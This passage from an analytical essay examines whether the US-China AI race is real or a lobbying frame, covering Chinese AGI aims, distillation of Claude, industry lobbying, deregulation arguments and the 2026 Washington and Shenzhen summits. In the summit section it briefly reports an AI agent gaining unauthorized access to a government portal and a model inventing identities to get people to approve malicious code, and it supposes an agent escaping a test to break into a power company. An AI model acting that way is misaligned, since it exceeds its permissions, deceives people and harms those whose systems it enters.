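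Some Chinese companies' goals go beyond the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues also cite a state commitment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) to AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing told leading AI figures to avoid traveling to the United States. The travel warning suggests that the government sees China's AI researchers as a strategic asset. The spending is weaker evidence of a race, since a government that cared most about factories would probably also invest in robots.

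Chinese developers don't all mean the same thing by AGI, either. Many in Silicon Valley expect to reach it by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots is also an investment in AGI, and the two countries' goals are less distinct than Liu's article suggests.

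Distillation is the most direct evidence of competition at the frontier. Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had run campaigns to copy its Claude models, using about 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes testimony that such copying, along with theft of trade secrets, benefits China's economy and military. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* argues that Chinese developers narrowed the gap at the Communist Party's behest and with its help.

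Campaigns of this size show that Chinese laboratories strongly want their models to match American ones. They don't show who ordered the copying, because a company that only wanted more customers would have the same motive. Distillation also helps a laboratory stay close to the leader rather than get ahead, since the leader's model has to exist first. An American company that paid for the research still has reason to object, and a general still has reason to worry about what China can do with a model that is nearly as good.

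Chinese discussion of superintelligence has become more serious since Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

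An American who expects a race could find the essay alarming, because it suggests that people close to the Party's leadership no longer think superintelligence is science fiction. A government that thinks so has no reason to race toward it. If Beijing comes to believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, it may also decide that it can't let the United States have one first. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Party would wake up to AGI in this way.

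But the essay's subject is danger, and a government that fears losing control of AI has a selfish reason to want limits on it. Mutual restraint depends on both governments seeing that danger, and until recently there was little public sign that Beijing did. The essay is about global governance, so its authors may also have wanted to strengthen China's position in negotiations. We can't tell from the text alone which reading is right. A sudden move to pool the country's chips would support the first, and an offer to accept inspections would support the second.

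A month before the essay appeared, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", but that the American story might eventually push it to start. The case that China has other priorities is strong for 2025 and most of 2026, but Beijing could change its policy quickly.

### How the race works in American politics

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The companies that responded when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025 seem to have agreed. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Liu's account, invoked it in every policy proposal, including those for faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. It also warned that state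 AI laws could undermine national security. According to Abiri, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful systems.

A year earlier, California's legislature had considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The website's warning left out that China regulates its own developers. Abiri notes that under rules from 2023, companies offering generative AI there must register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values".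 Those rules largely target political content, so they are no substitute for the tests in SB 1047.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Advertisements for the ban argued that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. Congress did not enact the ban. Its defeat is at least one large exception to Samm Sacks's rule, and a reason not to attribute every success of the companies that invoke the race to that argument.

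The companies wanted many of these things before they began citing China to argue for them. *US China AI Race*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how industry and national security figures used the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to seek state support. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, also by AI Now, observes that OpenAI's Sam Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months.

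In the dispute over chips, both sides say they are trying to beat China. Anthropic wants tight export controls so that Chinese laboratories fall behind. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies have reached the limits of what they can earn under the controls, and that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

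Each company defines victory in a way that suits its business, which supports the charge that the framing serves its promoters. But this doesn't support the stronger claim that the industry invented the race to get one set of policies, because the companies want opposite policies. It seems more likely that officials were already afraid of China and that companies learned to use that fear to argue for what they wanted. If so, the framing is little help in deciding which policy is right.

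### What giving up regulation would have to achieve

"Regulation Sacrifice" is Abiri's term for the idea that a country should drop safety rules now, get ahead, and write the rules later from a position of strength. He doesn't dispute that there is a race, but finds that the sacrifice would help win it only if three assumptions are all true.

One assumption behind racing is that a burst of speed produces a durable lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. If a lead disappears that fast, the leading country never gets to write the rules from a position of strength. This reply is weaker if AI soon starts to improve itself.

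Supporters of sacrificing regulation also assume that rules slow companies enough that removing the rules would make a real difference. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and that companies report benefits from well-designed oversight. This is the weaker part of his case, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI rules could slow companies more, because a factory can fit a filter and keep running, while a laboratory might have to hold back its best model for six months.

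Finally, the extra speed has to improve national security more than the missing safeguards harm it. Abiri considers cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder for a terrorist to build a virus, which benefits Americans whether or not their country is ahead of China. Dropping such a check to move faster would make the United States less safe even if it won the race.

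The argument works better against wholesale deregulation than against any particular repeal. Fifty different state laws might cost companies a great deal and prevent few disasters, in which case a single federal law could be both faster and safer. But a company that opposes a particular rule by saying "We can't let China get the upper hand" should also be able to explain how much the rule delays its work, how long the lead gained by repealing it would last, and what danger the rule was preventing.

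Beijing has also loosened some of its planned AI regulation. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If each government uses the other's leniency to justify its own, both can end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen alone. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

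### What a motive can prove

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. American arms makers profited from the Cold War, but the Soviet missiles were real. Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology lobby with earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from confrontation, and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is a good reason to check what such groups say, particularly when outsiders can't easily see their evidence, but it isn't a substitute for checking.

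Some claims that China is racing to build AGI have been checked, and they have held up poorly. Liu recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Altman, while seeking billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI, and Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". These criticisms matter more than a list of the companies' investments because they address whether China was doing what Altman and the commission claimed.

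The critics' claims need the same scrutiny, since they too have supporters with something to gain. Nvidia can sell more chips if Washington believes that China only wants AI for its factories. Chinese officials and state media benefit if foreigners see the race as an American invention, because export controls then look like an attempt to hold China back. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". He was accusing the United States of zero-sum thinking while his own government was trying to take the lead. A Chinese editorial that agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore adds nothing to his evidence, although China's interest in his argument doesn't make him wrong.

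Public documents also can't rule out a secret program. In 1943, the American government was building an atomic bomb that did not appear in its published plans. A secret AGI project in China would be harder to hide in some ways, because it would need large data centers, a lot of electricity, and many advanced chips, which China is short of. It might be easier to hide inside a company such as Alibaba, which already has data centers and a public reason to train large models. The lack of any visible project is therefore fairly good evidence that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power for AGI, but much weaker evidence about what it has asked individual companies to do.

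## What the record of US–China talks shows

If race talk blocks cooperation, negotiations between the two governments should be rare or empty, and officials should give the race as their reason for not agreeing to more. Both have happened at times. But American and Chinese officials have held only a handful of meetings on AI, and nobody can rerun them without the race talk. We can see from the record when race talk didn't prevent an agreement, but we can't easily tell which further agreements the two sides would have reached without it.

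### From Bletchley to a two-year gap

The United States and China both signed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They and more than two dozen other governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, intentional or not. China attended even though the Biden administration had tightened its chip controls on China two weeks earlier.

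Later that month Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so only China's commitment was new.

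Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years before the governments said they would resume, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. The halt began under Biden, well before the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, so the plan's language of dominance can't have caused it.

The Action Plan may still have made the talks harder to restart. The Chinese participant who complained about its first line at the Shanghai conference was describing a debate inside China that would not appear in any diplomatic record. Publicly, Beijing still supported cooperation. At the same conference, three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI. His government had probably prepared the proposal before it saw the plan, so the proposal is only weak evidence that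 the plan did no damage.

### Washington, September 2026

Fear of AI itself seems to have led the two governments to resume talks. According to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put the subject at the top of the leaders' agenda. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) lists some of the events behind that concern. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a security test and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

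Dario Amodei responded with an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should also slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. Both governments treated the warnings as a move in the race. Trump dismissed the existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's remarks a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

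This episode supports the critics more than anything else in the talks. Amodei proposed a slowdown for everyone's safety, and officials in each capital concluded that it would benefit the other country. But the Chinese complaint was about policy as well as framing. Amodei wanted to withhold chips from China while asking for its help, and softer wording would not have hidden that.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

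Each government then published its account of the results. The two governments had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The accounts match closely except on what to call the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but China's State Council still called it AI. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

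A zero-sum view has trouble explaining arrangements like an incident channel. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. Beijing might have a few hours to decide whether this is an attack, and both countries would be better off if Washington could call and explain. But the call would help only if Beijing believed it, and officials would have to know when to make it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

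### Shenzhen, November 2026

The US Commerce Department issued a rule tightening chip restrictions on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion to China. Data centers anywhere in the world also need a license to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" that ran against the two countries' "common understandings", and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

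The timing could have been a bargaining tactic, since Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before meeting its leader. It could also have been domestic politics. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had failed to stop chip smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also pushed for the incident channel in September, so his department was both restricting China's computing power and negotiating safeguards with it.

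Xi went ahead with the meeting. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

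Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Reports of this agreement rest on his remarks, and his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". An agreement covering every decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while one covering only major actions might let a swarm of drones choose thousands of targets after a general has approved the operation.

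A human can count as "involved" by studying a target for an hour or by pressing a button every ten seconds. A week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The new understanding covers far more military uses of AI than the Lima statement, but it's much harder to say what would violate it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

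### Did the framing get in the way?

Critics can point out that three years of diplomacy have produced no limit on what either country's AI companies may build. Before the September summit, Chris Hyams, a former technology executive on the board of a political group that supports AI guardrails, argued in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026) that safety should be a shared priority, "not a race for dominance". The leaders delivered less than he asked for. Sarah Kreps also blames the rivalry, though she thinks faster AGI development might be stabilizing. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes bold joint action very difficult.

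Trump has given the race with China as his reason for opposing AI regulation. He has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Critics can therefore cite his own words to connect the race framing to his policy. But politicians use the arguments that persuade their audience, and Trump might oppose AI regulation even if China had no AI industry. His statements show that the framing helps him defend the policy, but they don't establish whether it caused the policy.

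The other reading is that talks expanded while the race rhetoric continued. In 2024 there was one meeting of officials and one sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026 there was a standing dialogue, a planned incident channel, and discussion of AI at two summits within two months, all under a president who talks more about winning than his predecessor did. American officials used race language before, during and after the halt, so that language alone can't explain why the talks stopped or restarted. The AI incidents of 2026 are a better explanation for the restart.

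Bessent sees no conflict between the two tracks. He said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". His position is coherent, and critics who say that competitors can't cooperate are wrong about modest agreements of this kind. Their argument is stronger for limits on AI development itself, because those limits would affect who leads.

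Distrust also explains much of the difficulty, and it comes from more than speeches about AI. Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the abilities of American models, and Beijing has accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. After years of export controls, a Chinese official would find that warning plausible even without hearing American speeches about dominance.

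Verification may be an even larger obstacle. The agreements so far require very little of it. Each government can tell whether the other answers the phone or attends a meeting, but foreign satellites can't show whether a human approved a drone strike or how fast an AI laboratory is improving its models. If the leaders had stopped using race language in 2023, they would still have faced this problem, and the talks might have got about as far as they did.

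### Tests of race language

Experiments can separate the effect of language from other events between two countries. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and the other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

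The article about staying ahead made little difference. One of the warnings, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced support for military investment. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. Their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated, so those who wanted to compete harder were about as willing to cooperate as anyone else.

That result counts against the claim that race talk turns people against cooperation, but it's far from a refutation. Everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had first heard that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares different messages about a race, and can't show how people respond when nobody mentions one. A few paragraphs in a survey are also a poor substitute for a decade of speeches, and the respondents were not the people who negotiate with Beijing.

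Role-playing games come closer to the decisions that leaders face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators saw races destabilize the simulated world, and saw players reach international agreements but struggle to make them last. That difficulty resembles the worry about the 2026 summits. However, the designers built competition into the game and didn't compare sessions with and without race language.

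### Cooperation between rivals

Several proposals accept that the United States will keep competing. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, call for a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States tries to lead in AI and works with China on shared dangers. They think China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. They argue that export controls have slowed China, but that its engineers are skilled and a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold, so the United States can't rely on building bigger systems forever.

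Brundage and Werner find that the two countries' interests match at the extremes, where neither wants humans to lose control of AI or a terrorist to use it to design a new pathogen. In between, their interests diverge over who gains more and who has power over whom. Brundage and Werner don't believe that governments can simply compete on capabilities and share everything about safety, because the two are too closely connected. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful to an army.

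Their first step would be to reassure Beijing that the United States doesn't mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their survival, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or merge their AI efforts into one national champion. Washington could also pay to fix security flaws in open-source software, which would protect Chinese users along with everyone else.

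Brundage and Werner predicted that Trump's interest in making deals might create an opening with China, and the 2026 summits partly support this prediction. He negotiated over AI while still talking about winning. But China still lacks reassurance, since a Chinese official reading the November chip rule would have found little to suggest that America's lead was harmless to China.

A week before the Washington summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that the United States has a security interest in AI talks even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. Such talks require less than the verified commitments Brundage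 and Werner want, and they're close to what the governments went on to do. A defender of the race can accept them without giving up anything. But they leave the speed of development unchanged, and many of the critics are worried about that speed.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal for a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. This is the condition for cooperation in a stag hunt, and she proposes to meet it through enforcement.

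Thorbecke wants to keep AI talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, so that existential risks don't become bargaining chips. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China. In effect, Washington would give up throttling in exchange for an agreement on pace.

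Salib's argument gives some support to the idea that a lead provides leverage, but only for a government willing to trade away part of that lead. If Washington's goal is to stay ahead forever, it can threaten China but has nothing to offer in return. The events of November don't settle whether pressure works, because the chip rule preceded a vague understanding and no public evidence connects the two. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under license because it was trying to build its own. If that continues, threats to withhold American chips will become somewhat less effective, though Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

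### Whether a deal would bind only the United States

An American who accepts all this can still object that a deal would hold back only the United States. If Washington promised to limit its laboratories, journalists, courts, Congress and unhappy employees would help to expose a violation. Coxon's resignation was front-page news within days. A researcher at a Chinese laboratory who discovered a secret project would have fewer people to tell and more to fear. Trump's claim that regulation would help China partly depends on this difference.

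The objection that an agreement would bind only the United States is weak against the agreements of 2026, such as the phone line, because they limit neither side. The objection is much stronger against a promise to slow down that nobody could check, and Wagman's condition for restraint would also rule out that promise.

Brundage and Werner would check promises by tracking the use of computing power, since training the largest models takes a great many chips. They suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Those explosions shook the ground, whereas data center inspectors would have to work out what thousands of identical chips were calculating without learning the owner's secrets.

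Chinese officials have a similar worry. Trump's administration announced in early 2025 that it wouldn't enforce a Biden-era chip rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. No treaty was involved, but Beijing could reasonably ask whether an AI agreement with one president would survive the next. Inspections would address fears of secret cheating, but they wouldn't stop a new president from openly withdrawing.
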